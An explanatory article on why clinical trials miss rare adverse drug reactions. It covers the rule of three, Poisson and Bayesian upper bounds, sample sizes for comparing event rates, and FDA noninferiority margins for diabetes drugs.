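# Statistical limits of detecting rare adverse drug events before approval

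## How drugs are tested and how side effects are counted

Before selling a new drug, a company must test it on people in clinical trials and persuade a regulator that its benefits outweigh its harms. Trials measure common harms well but rare ones badly. Suppose a drug kills 1 in every 10,000 people who take it, and that 3,000 people take it in trials and 2 million after it goes on sale. On average, the drug would kill 0.3 people in the trials and 200 after it goes on sale. The chance that the regulator would see no deaths from the drug in the trials is about 74%.

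The gap in this example comes from the numbers alone, not from carelessness or fraud. Many statistical methods in drug safety are designed to narrow it, either by getting more information from trial data or by monitoring patients after approval.

### Trial phases and approval

In the United States, a company first files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application contains animal test results, manufacturing details and trial plans, and the agency has 30 days to review it. The trials then run in phases. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives typical sizes for them. Phase 1 takes several months and tests how much of the drug the body tolerates in 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and involves up to several hundred patients with the disease. Researchers use the results to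 plan phase 3, which tests whether the drug benefits patients. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 people, takes one to four years and supplies most of the safety data. About 70% of drugs pass phase 1, 33% pass phase 2 and 25–30% pass phase 3, so 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 pass all three. Phase 4 trials follow approval. A drug's safety database consists of all the people who took it in studies before approval, with the record of what happened to them.

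Phase 3 trials usually have a control group, which receives a placebo or an existing treatment. Researchers assign patients to the groups at random, so the groups should be similar in age, severity of illness and other characteristics, including unmeasured ones. If outcomes then differ by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. Without random assignment, doctors might give the new drug mainly to their sickest patients, and it would look dangerous because those patients were sicker to begin with (an example of confounding). Many trials are also blinded, meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving which treatment.

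For decades the FDA's usual standard was two successful trials of this kind. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026) announced on the agency's behalf, in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, that the default would now be one well-controlled trial together with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory work on the drug's mechanism. This was in part already the practice. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 on, the most common number of studies behind an approval was one.

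The debate over whether to require one trial or two is mainly about whether drugs work, but the choice also affects safety. Dropping the second trial without enlarging the remaining one leaves fewer patients in whom a rare harm might appear. Prasad and Makary pair the change with an initiative to collect more data after approval, which would shift some of the search for rare harms to when the public is already taking the drug.

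### Adverse events, adverse reactions and the background rate

An adverse event is any harmful medical occurrence after a person takes a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A trial patient who breaks a leg while skiing has had an adverse event. An adverse reaction is an adverse event that the drug caused or is reasonably suspected of causing. The eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, the section of US federal regulations on harms during trials, uses the plain term "adverse reaction" only for events that a drug did cause, and treats suspected reactions as a separate category. FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), an internationally agreed guidance, requires only a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event. It also counts events that doctors or patients report unprompted as adverse reactions for regulatory purposes, even if the sender expresses no view on the cause.

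Both documents define a "serious" event by its outcome, such as death, a threat to life, disability, or hospital admission. A severe headache is usually not serious in this sense.

The more often an event happens without the drug, the more evidence it takes to suspect the drug. Under the eCFR rules, a single case is enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, in which the skin blisters and peels. One or a few cases may also be enough for an event that has no strong link to drugs but is rare in the population under study, such as a ruptured tendon. If the event is common among the patients anyway, the company has to pool the data and show that it occurs more often in the drug group than in a control group. According to *New FDA Regulation to Improve Safety Reporting in Clinical Trials* (2011), a company must report a single case of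 Stevens–Johnson syndrome within 15 days, but a heart attack in an elderly patient does not meet the threshold by itself.

The difference between the two is the background rate, which is how often an event occurs in comparable people who do not take the drug. If 5 in 1,000 older patients have a heart attack each year, then about 15 of 3,000 such patients will have one during a year-long trial, even if the drug is harmless.

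A count of cases is hard to interpret without a denominator. Incidence is the number of new cases divided by the number of people at risk, over a stated period. Two hundred deaths among 2 million users is an incidence of 1 in 10,000, while 200 deaths among 20,000 users is 1 in 100. After approval, the number of people at risk is often uncertain, and so is the share of cases reported. For this reason, under the European Commission's guideline on product information, companies may not calculate a reaction's frequency from the rate of spontaneous reports (reports of suspected reactions made outside any study).

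### Frequency bands

European product information sorts adverse reactions into five frequency bands. *Adverse Drug Reactions in Summaries of Product Characteristics and Patient Information Leaflets*, a page from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, traces these bands to the CIOMS III working group. The table also gives the average number of cases expected in the opening example, both in trials and on the market.

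| Band | Frequency | Cases among 3,000 trial patients | Cases among 2 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 300 or more | 200,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 to 300 | 20,000 to 200,000 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 to 30 | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 to 3 | 200 to 2,000 |
| Very rare | under 1 in 10,000 | under 0.3 | under 200 |

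The fatal reaction in the example sits on the lower edge of "rare".

The bands are easy to misread because they are based on crude incidence. If 6% of patients on the drug and 5% of patients on placebo had headaches, headache is listed as "common" because of the 6%, although the drug accounts for only about 1 headache per 100 patients. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) acknowledges in its model wording for cancer drugs that some of the listed events may come from the disease or from other medication. The European Commission allows companies to print the background incidence next to an important reaction, but this does not change the band.

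A reaction can also be assigned to a frequency band without any observed cases. For example, if a reaction is discovered only after approval and none of the 3,600 people in suitable studies had it, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,200, and the reaction is classed as "rare" under the guideline. Readers may mistake this for a measured frequency, but it is based on the highest rate consistent with the studies.

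### Statistical terms

Chance affects every trial result, and a few standard terms describe how much. Training material from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, uses a small caffeine trial as an example (Cochrane, 2022). Headaches occurred in 17 of 68 people who had caffeine and in 9 of 64 who had decaffeinated drinks, so the risks were 25% and 14%. The relative risk, or risk ratio, is the first risk divided by the second, or about 1.8.

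A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the relative risk of headache in the caffeine trial, the interval runs from roughly 0.85 to 3.7. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, so these data are compatible with caffeine having no effect on headaches and also with caffeine more than tripling the risk. For rare harms, often only the upper bound matters. This is the highest event rate compatible with the data at a given confidence level (95% unless otherwise stated). If none of 3,000 patients dies, the upper bound on the death rate is about 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate in the opening example.

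The odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, as the relative risk compares the risks. Odds are the number of people with the event divided by the number without it, so the caffeine group's odds of a headache are 17 to 51, the other group's are 9 to 55, and the odds ratio is about 2.0. Odds and risk differ less as events become rarer. In Cochrane's examples, when 130 people out of 165 are still awake, the risk is 0.79 and the odds are 3.71, but when 5 people out of 65 have a headache, the risk is 0.077 and the odds are 0.083. At 1 in 10,000 the two are practically identical, so readers can treat odds ratios from studies of rare harms as relative risks.

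Neither ratio shows how many people a drug harms. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) distinguishes ratio measures from difference measures such as the risk difference, which is one risk minus the other. Among 2 million users, a relative risk of 2 could mean 200 extra cases if the risk rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, or 200,000 if it rises from 1 to 2 in 10.

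A study can find a difference where none exists, which is called a false positive, or it can miss a real one. Prasad and Makary calculate that an inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial and a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing beneficial in both of two trials. Chance can also make a harmless drug look harmful. A study's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If a single death counted as detection, the trials in the opening example would have 26% power. In practice one death might not convince anybody, and the power would then be lower.

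### Why trials stay small

Companies design phase 3 trials to show a benefit, and benefits are usually far more common than rare harms. A trial with about 800 patients, half of them on the drug, has an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the recovery rate from 40% to 50%. Most of the patients needed to detect a death that occurs in 1 in 10,000 patients would be unnecessary for showing that the drug works.

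Larger trials would also be expensive. Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, compared research spending with trial activity at 268 drug developers and estimated that each additional month of one patient's participation was associated with about $6,475 in spending. At that rate, enlarging a one-year programme from 3,000 to 30,000 patients would add about $2.1 billion. The median direct research cost of the drugs they studied, all approved in 2019, was $150 million. This extrapolation probably overstates the cost of enrolling more people, since the estimate also spreads laboratory work and overheads across patients. Gotham, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Cost analysis of the TB-PRACTECAL clinical trial on novel tuberculosis treatment regimens*, examined the accounts of a trial that the charity Médecins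 Sans Frontières ran in relatively low-resource settings. It still cost €33.9 million, or €61,460 per patient, which implies only about 550 patients.

Some diseases have too few patients for a large trial. *Participation of the elderly, women, and minorities in pivotal trials* covers 92 uses of new drugs that the FDA approved between 2011 and 2013, and 30 of those uses had orphan status, the US designation for treatments of rare diseases.

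Delaying approval also harms people who are already ill. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts, without waiting for proof of longer survival. According to Prasad and Makary, US cancer statistics later showed a dramatic change in mortality as doctors adopted the drug, and Swedish data showed patients' life expectancy restored. Holding imatinib back until trials could rule out a 1-in-10,000 risk of death would almost certainly have killed more people than it protected.

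### How trial patients differ from later users

The arithmetic so far assumes that trial patients resemble the people who will later take the drug, but they often do not. Researchers restrict who can join a trial, partly to protect fragile people and partly to keep the results easy to interpret. *Randomized controlled trials*, a chapter of an online textbook, cites a 2020 trial that admitted people aged 16 or over who were healthy or had a stable chronic condition. It excluded anyone with a history of Covid-19, an immunocompromising condition or treatment that suppresses the immune system. Only 1,150 of the 44,820 people screened failed to meet the criteria, but that count cannot include people who knew they were ineligible and never applied.

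After approval, doctors may prescribe a drug to older and sicker patients than those in the trials, to people who take several other medicines, and for much longer than any trial lasted. The European Commission's guideline addresses some of these gaps in the evidence. It provides standard wording for drugs whose safety in children has not been established. Under the guideline, companies should also name groups who are at increased risk of a reaction, or are the only people at risk, such as patients with impaired kidneys or a particular genotype.

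A bigger trial does not help if the people at risk are not in it. Suppose a drug kills 1 in 500 patients with severe kidney disease and nobody else, and these patients make up 5% of its users. Among 2 million users, 100,000 have the disease and 200 of them die, the same number as in the opening example. Trials that exclude these patients would record no deaths from the drug, whether they had 3,000 participants or 300,000.

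### Events that never occur and events that nobody recognises

One problem is that the harmful event may never occur in the trial, because too few people took the drug or because the people at risk were not among them. This is the main obstacle to detecting an event as distinctive as Stevens–Johnson syndrome, since even one case would raise suspicion.

The second problem is that the event may occur but be mistaken for ordinary illness. Among the older patients described earlier, 5 in 1,000 have a heart attack each year. If a drug caused one more per 1,000, 3,000 patients taking it would have about 18 heart attacks in a year instead of 15. The extra three would look like the others, so doctors could not identify them, and even if the drug had no effect, chance would produce 18 or more about a quarter of the time. This harm is ten times as frequent as the fatal reaction in the opening example,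 and the extra heart attacks are in the trial data. Among 2 million users, the drug would cause 2,000 heart attacks a year, in addition to the 10,000 expected without it.

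## The rule of three and what zero events prove

Under the rule of three, when none of n patients has an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/n. This gives the earlier upper bound of 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 patients without a death. Doctors still learn the rule in this form. For example, *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three* (Aronson, 2025) gives upper bounds of 3% after 100 patients without an event and 0.3% after 1,000.

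Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in 1983 with their paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, but the rule is older. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, trace it in the medical literature to 1975 and consider its origin unknown.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. Eypasch and colleagues therefore thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for removing an appendix based on a single series.

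### Deriving the rule

Suppose every patient has the same probability p of having the event. One patient avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent patients all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the less likely a trial without events becomes. The upper bound is the rate at which that probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

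n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 2.996, and p ≈ 3/n. Without the approximation, the solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The two hardly differ:

| Patients without an event | Exact upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.50% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.994% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

The exact formula is still useful for very small studies. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it to plan tests of treatments that might protect patients' hearing from cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take cisplatin with the protective treatment and none loses hearing, the 90% upper bound on the rate of hearing loss is 28%, just under 31%.

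Replacing 0.05 with another accepted error rate changes the multiplier from 3.0 to 1.6 at 80% confidence, 2.3 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. Some statisticians use 3.7 for a 95% limit. Bland does so in *Detecting a single event* because a conventional 95% interval leaves a 2.5% error at each end. After 1,000 patients without an event, Bland's limit is 0.37%, compared with 0.30% under the rule of three.

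The most common textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when no events are observed. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval shrinks to the single value zero. According to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), medical papers often gave no interval in this situation.

### One, two or three events

The same reasoning works when a few patients have had the event. If the event is rare, the number of cases approximately follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k cases is e^(−m) × mᵏ/k!, where m = np is the average number expected. After one observed case, the upper bound is the rate at which one case or none would have a 5% probability:

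e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05

The solution is m ≈ 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/n. Two and three cases give 6.3/n and 7.8/n.

The equation can also be solved the other way round. With n fixed, it gives the highest plausible rate. With the rate fixed, it gives the number of patients at which the chance of seeing k cases or fewer drops to 5%, which means a 95% chance of seeing more than k. The multipliers are therefore the same in both halves of this table:

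| Cases seen | Upper bound | Bound if n = 3,000 | Cases wanted | Patients needed at 1 in 1,000 | Patients needed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 1,000 | at least 1 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 630 | at least 2 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 480 | at least 3 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1 in 390 | at least 4 | 7,800 | 78,000 |

Trials need 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of finding even one case of a 1-in-1,000 reaction. Onakpoya (2017), in *Rare adverse events in clinical trials*, uses this figure to explain why monitoring after approval matters. If doctors would dismiss a single case as a coincidence, the trials need 4,700 patients or more.

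The first case also raises the lower end of the range above zero. In *First time seeing a rare event*, Cook puts the 95% interval after one case at roughly 0.1/n to 4.7/n. For 3,000 patients, this is 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 640, so the rate remains uncertain by a factor of almost 50.

Planning a trial around zero events is risky even for a fairly safe drug. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) considers repeated yes-or-no trials, where ruling out an event rate of 1% takes 299 in a row without an event. It puts the chance of such a run at only 22% if the true rate is 0.5%, comfortably below the limit. A company that needs to demonstrate a limit should therefore plan a larger trial, in which a few cases would still leave the upper bound low enough.

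### Patient-years

When patients take a drug for different lengths of time, researchers count patient-years, the total time all patients spent on the drug. If no event occurs in T patient-years, the upper bound is 3/T events per patient-year. In an example from Hammad and colleagues, 6,000 patients take a drug for six months each, for a total of 3,000 patient-years. If none has liver failure, the bound is 1 case per 1,000 patient-years. That is 100 times the example's assumed background rate, so the trials could have missed a very large relative increase.

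This version assumes the risk stays constant over time. One thousand patients followed for three years also make 3,000 patient-years, but the two groups are not interchangeable. If the reaction develops only after a year of treatment, the 6,000 short-term patients provide no information about it. If it occurs only in the first month, later follow-up adds nothing, and the 1,000 long-term patients give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 per patient.

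### Reading the bound

If none of 3,000 patients has the reaction, the upper bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000, or 2,000 cases among 2 million users after approval. The result is compatible with that many cases, with the 200 deaths in the opening example, and with no cases at all.

The bound depends on the number of patients and is not an estimate of the rate, so a small trial produces a high bound even for a harmless drug. This can distort the frequency bands of reactions discovered after approval. A reaction that none of 600 trial patients had would get a bound of 1 in 200 and count as "uncommon", even if it affects only 1 in 50,000. Hammad and colleagues call such results paradoxical. The opposite mistake is to treat zero cases as proof of zero risk. Under the European Commission's guideline, companies should not claim in the side-effects section that a specific reaction is absent.

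If the true rate of an adverse event were 1 in 1,000 or more, at most about 5% of trials with 3,000 patients would end without a case. This is the probability of seeing no cases given the rate, so the 95% confidence level is not the probability that the drug is safe, or even that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Calculating those probabilities also requires knowing how common harmful drugs were to begin with.

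Suppose that of 1,000 drugs in some class, 900 cause the reaction in 1 in 900 patients and the other 100 never cause it. Each drug goes through a trial with 3,000 patients. About 32 of the harmful drugs would have no cases by chance, and all 100 harmless ones would have none. Of these 132 drugs with no cases, 24% would have a true rate above the rule of three's upper bound of 1 in 1,000.

The rule of three limits the average number of events among another n patients, so it is also a mistake to treat three as a 95% limit on the actual number. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) take the rule to mean that three events could quite possibly occur among another n patients, which is correct as a warning. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that actual counts vary around their average. They find that a limit of three on the next count has between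 87.5% and 93.75% confidence and suggest a "Rule of Four". For 2 million users, the distinction between average and actual counts hardly matters, because a count with an average of 2,000 would rarely exceed 2,100.

### Bayesian alternatives

A Bayesian analysis gives a probability that the rate lies below some value. It combines a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about the rate before the trial, with the trial data to produce a posterior distribution. For a rate, statisticians often choose a Beta(a, b) prior, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). This prior is equivalent to earlier experience with a + b patients, of whom a had the event. After r events in n new patients, the posterior is Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

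*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject contrast agents to make scans clearer. An established agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. Under the rule of three, the upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8%, or 12 times the old agent's rate.

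A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Adding 167 patients without a reaction gives Beta(1, 168). Under this posterior, the probability that the rate exceeds some value x is (1 − x)¹⁶⁸. Setting this to 5% gives x = 1.8%, so the Bayesian bound nearly coincides with the rule of three. Other priors give quite different answers:

| Prior | Posterior | Average rate after the data | 95% upper bound |
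|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | Beta(1, 168) | 0.59% | 1.8% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5), Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 167.5) | 0.30% | 1.1% |
| Beta(1, 665.7) | Beta(1, 832.7) | 0.12% | 0.36% |
| Beta(0.042, 27.96) | Beta(0.042, 194.96) | 0.022% | 0.11% |

The top two priors are "non-informative", which means statisticians use them when they want the data to dominate. The choice between them usually makes little difference, but it matters when there are zero events. As *a* approaches zero in a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior, the upper bound also approaches zero. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior, partly because it agrees with the rule of three.

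Winkler and colleagues take the disagreement as a reason to use real information instead. A uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the new agent harms more than half of patients, which no radiologist would believe. They set the prior average for the new agent's rate to the old agent's 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. This prior gives the last row of the table, where the upper bound is a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value.

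This prior favors the new agent before any patient has received it. Fitting a Beta distribution to those two figures implies a probability of about two-thirds that the new agent's rate is under 1 in a million. As a result, the average rate drops to a seventh of the old agent's after only 167 patients without a reaction. Yet if the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. The prior in the third row has the same average of 0.15% but is much less favorable to the agent, and it gives a bound three times as high.

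Winkler and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the prior. When they hold the prior's average at 0.15% and vary its weight from 1 to 5,000 patients, the bound never exceeds 0.4%. Their case is strongest when a new drug closely resembles an old one with a well-measured risk. For a new kind of drug, there may be little to base a prior on, and a company and its regulator could disagree about which prior to use, whereas they would both get the same bound from the rule of three.

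### When risks are compared or combined

Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a genetic disorder that affects 1 in 250,000 babies. About 13,000 babies had taken the experimental test before her, all with correct negative results. The chance that Casey had the disorder depended on how often the test gave false positives. If the false-positive rate was zero, she certainly had it. If the rate was at the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, her chance of having it was under 2%. Winkler and colleagues estimated her chance at 5.3%, using the average false-positive rate from a posterior distribution that included expert opinion about the test. Although the rule-of-three bound looks cautious, using it would have led doctors to understate the danger to Casey.

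Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object to using bounds to compare risks. In one example, a hospital changes its treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and has no preventable deaths in 50 patients. The national rate is 1 in 100. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, so the new treatment could look six times worse than the old. They propose 2/(5n) as an estimate for zero events, which gives 0.8% and suggests an improvement.

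An upper bound for one treatment should not be compared with an estimate for another, but the proposed formula makes thin evidence look better than it is. Even with no improvement, 50 patients would have no preventable deaths about 61% of the time. The upper bound of 6% correctly reflects that the hospital cannot yet tell whether there was an improvement. A better comparison uses the data from both groups at once. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* covers conventional and Bayesian intervals for the relative risk, and shows that a trial with no events in one group can still provide clear evidence if the other group has enough of them.

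Quigley and colleagues also warn that estimates become more pessimistic as analysts combine more bounds. Suppose that none of 3,000 patients has any of ten reactions. The upper bound for each reaction is 1 in 1,000, and adding the ten bounds gives 1 in 100 for having at least one of them. But since no patient had any of the ten, the rule applies directly to "at least one of the ten reactions" and gives a bound of 1 in 1,000, so the sum is ten times too high.

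The rule can also be too optimistic when applied to a list of reactions. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 possible reactions, each of which occurs in 1 in 1,000 patients. By chance, about five of them will be missing from a trial of 3,000 patients. For each of those five, the rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, which only just covers the true rate. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026) discuss a bound that covers all the missing reactions together in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*. The bound is ln(M/0.05)/n, where M is the number of reactions on the list and n is the number of patients. For 100 reactions and 3,000 patients, it is about 1 in 400. M has to include the reactions that did occur, because counting only the missing ones makes the bound too low.

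### Assumptions behind the rule

The derivation multiplies together each patient's probability of having no event, which is valid only if patients' outcomes are independent. Suppose 3,000 patients receive a drug from 300 batches, ten patients to a batch, and a contaminated batch harms all ten. The trial then provides only 300 independent chances to see the harm, and the upper bound on the risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

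The derivation also assumes that every patient has the same risk. If risks differ, the bound applies to the average risk among people like those in the trial. A high-risk group, such as carriers of a particular gene variant, may have a risk far above that bound. Hammad and colleagues note that the rule also works for subgroups, but the bounds are much weaker. If 150 of the 3,000 patients are over 80, the upper bound for that age group is 1 in 50.

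Doctors must also notice and record every case. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. According to Onakpoya, trial reports sometimes omit adverse events with frequencies below 2%, or in some cases below 5%, even when the researchers have collected them.

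If a trial detects only a fraction d of cases, each patient's probability of having a recorded case is dp instead of p, and the upper bound on p becomes 3/(dn). If the trial detects half of cases, zero recorded cases among 3,000 patients gives an upper bound of 1 in 500, which allows up to 4,000 cases among 2 million users. If it detects a fifth, the bound is 1 in 200, or 10,000 cases.

Short follow-up has a similar effect, since patients who stop before a reaction can develop do not count towards n. If only 1,000 of the 3,000 patients took the drug for long enough, and doctors recognised half of the cases, the bound would be 3/500. Among 2 million long-term users, a rate at that bound would mean 12,000 cases.

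## Detecting an increase in events that also occur without the drug

The rule of three applies when nobody in a trial had the event. If the event also occurs without the drug, as heart attacks do, researchers have to show that the drug group had more cases than the control group and that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This usually takes far more patients than finding a single case.

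### How many patients a comparison needs

Call the risk of the event p₀ in the control group and p₁ in the drug group. If each group has n patients, the standard error of the difference between the observed risks is

√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n)

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens in about 5% of trials of a harmless drug. For an 80% chance of crossing that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the number of patients per group:

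n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

If a drug doubles the risk of an event from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 patients per group and 47,000 in all. If the drug caused the same 1 extra case per 1,000 patients but the event never occurred without it, 3,000 treated patients would give a 95% chance of at least one case, and 1,600 would give an 80% chance.

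For rare events, n is roughly 7.85 × (2b + e)/e², where b is the background rate and e is the excess caused by the drug. Once the background is much larger than the excess, the number of patients grows in proportion to the background and to the inverse square of the excess. The table gives the patients needed per group for 80% power:

| Background rate | Excess of 1 in 500 | Excess of 1 in 1,000 | Excess of 1 in 2,000 |
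|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,300 | 9,400 | 22,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7,800 | 23,500 | 78,400 |
| 5 in 1,000 | 23,400 | 85,900 | 328,000 |
| 10 in 1,000 | 42,700 | 163,000 | 637,000 |

The top row is only a rough guide, because the control group would have about two cases or fewer and the formula works poorly with such small counts. In the bottom row, halving the excess almost quadruples the number of patients.

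The middle entry in the third row is for the earlier example of a drug that raises the yearly heart attack risk from 5 to 6 in 1,000. With 3,000 patients per group instead of 85,900, the trial would have about an 8% chance of finding a significant difference, hardly more than the 5% for a drug with no effect.

### When a few cases are enough

Now suppose a drug causes liver failure instead of heart attacks, also in 1 of every 1,000 patients a year. Hammad and colleagues assumed a background rate of 1 case per 100,000 patient-years in their liver failure example. Among 3,000 patients treated for a year, the drug would cause three cases on average, with an 80% chance of at least two. Without the drug, the chance of two or more cases would be about 1 in 2,300. Two cases would therefore be strong evidence even without a control group, whereas detecting the same excess of heart attacks takes about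 172,000 patients.

This reasoning depends on an accurate background rate. If the patients' illness or other medicines made liver failure ten times as common among them, two or more cases would occur by chance in about 1 trial in 27.

### Trials that exclude a stated increase

A small trial will usually find no significant difference in heart attacks even if the drug causes them, so a company could make a harmful drug look safe by studying too few patients. A noninferiority trial reverses the burden of proof. The company and the regulator agree on the smallest increase they would consider unacceptable, known as the margin, and the company has to show that the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below it. A small trial will probably fail because its interval is wide.

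These trials usually measure the hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' event rates among patients who have not yet had the event. *6 choose 4* (Yung, Rufibach and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formulas. If the groups are equal in size and have d events between them, the logarithm of the estimated hazard ratio has a standard error of about 2/√d. This formula does not include the number of patients, so researchers set a target number of events and run the trial until they reach it.

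For 90% power, the 0.84 in the earlier formula becomes 1.28. If the drug truly has no effect, the number of events needed to exclude a margin M is

d = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

A margin of 1.8 requires about 122 events (42.0/0.3455), and a margin of 1.3 requires about 611 (42.0/0.0688). SAS Institute (2015) gets the same two figures from its statistical software.

With 122 events, the trial succeeds if the estimated hazard ratio is below about 1.26. A drug that really raised the risk by 30% would pass about 44% of the time, so a margin of 1.8 gives little protection against moderate harm. With 611 events, the estimate must be below about 1.11.

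Researchers who expect a benefit can plan for fewer events. Yung and colleagues discuss POLARIX, a trial that tested a new drug combination for a type of lymphoma and had to check whether it shortened survival. If the true hazard ratio for death is 0.8, a trial needs only 178 deaths to exclude a ratio of 1.3 with 90% power. But if the treatment made no difference to survival, a trial with 178 deaths would have only about a 42% chance of excluding 1.3. After 131 deaths in POLARIX, the confidence interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.67 to 1.33, so it narrowly failed to exclude 1.3. The FDA's advisers still voted in favour of the combination, which had clearly delayed progression of the cancer.

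### The FDA's diabetes guidance

The margins of 1.8 and 1.3 come from FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), a guidance that followed a dispute over heart attacks among users of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. FDA asked companies to show, before applying for approval of a new drug for type 2 diabetes, that the upper bound on the risk ratio for cardiovascular events was below 1.8. If the bound was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company would generally have to run a trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. If the bound was below 1.3 before approval, a further trial was generally unnecessary.

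Passing the first margin did not guarantee approval. In an example from the guidance, the agency would not be reassured by an estimated ratio of 1.5 with an upper bound just under 1.8. An interval that narrow around 1.5 would exclude 1, so the trial would have shown harm.

The guidance also told companies to include older patients and patients with advanced disease or impaired kidneys. These patients are more like the drug's later users, and they have more heart attacks and strokes, so a trial reaches the required number of events sooner. Nauck and Quast (2021), in *Cardiovascular Safety and Benefits of Semaglutide in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes*, describe two trials that each needed at least 122 events to exclude a hazard ratio of 1.8. SUSTAIN 6 compared weekly semaglutide injections with placebo in 3,297 patients, most of whom already had cardiovascular or kidney disease. Over two years,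 6.6% of the semaglutide group and 8.9% of the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes. The hazard ratio was 0.74 (confidence interval 0.58 to 0.95). PIONEER 6 tested semaglutide tablets in 3,183 patients and found a hazard ratio of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.57 to 1.11). Both trials therefore excluded 1.3 as well as 1.8.

In semaglutide trials with lower-risk patients, there were only 0.7 to 0.9 such events per 100 patient-years. At that rate, 122 events would take about 15,000 patient-years and 611 events about 76,000.

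A margin expressed as a ratio can still allow many extra events. In patients like those in SUSTAIN 6's placebo group, a 30% increase would mean about 2.7 extra events per 100 patients over two years, or more than 50,000 among 2 million users.

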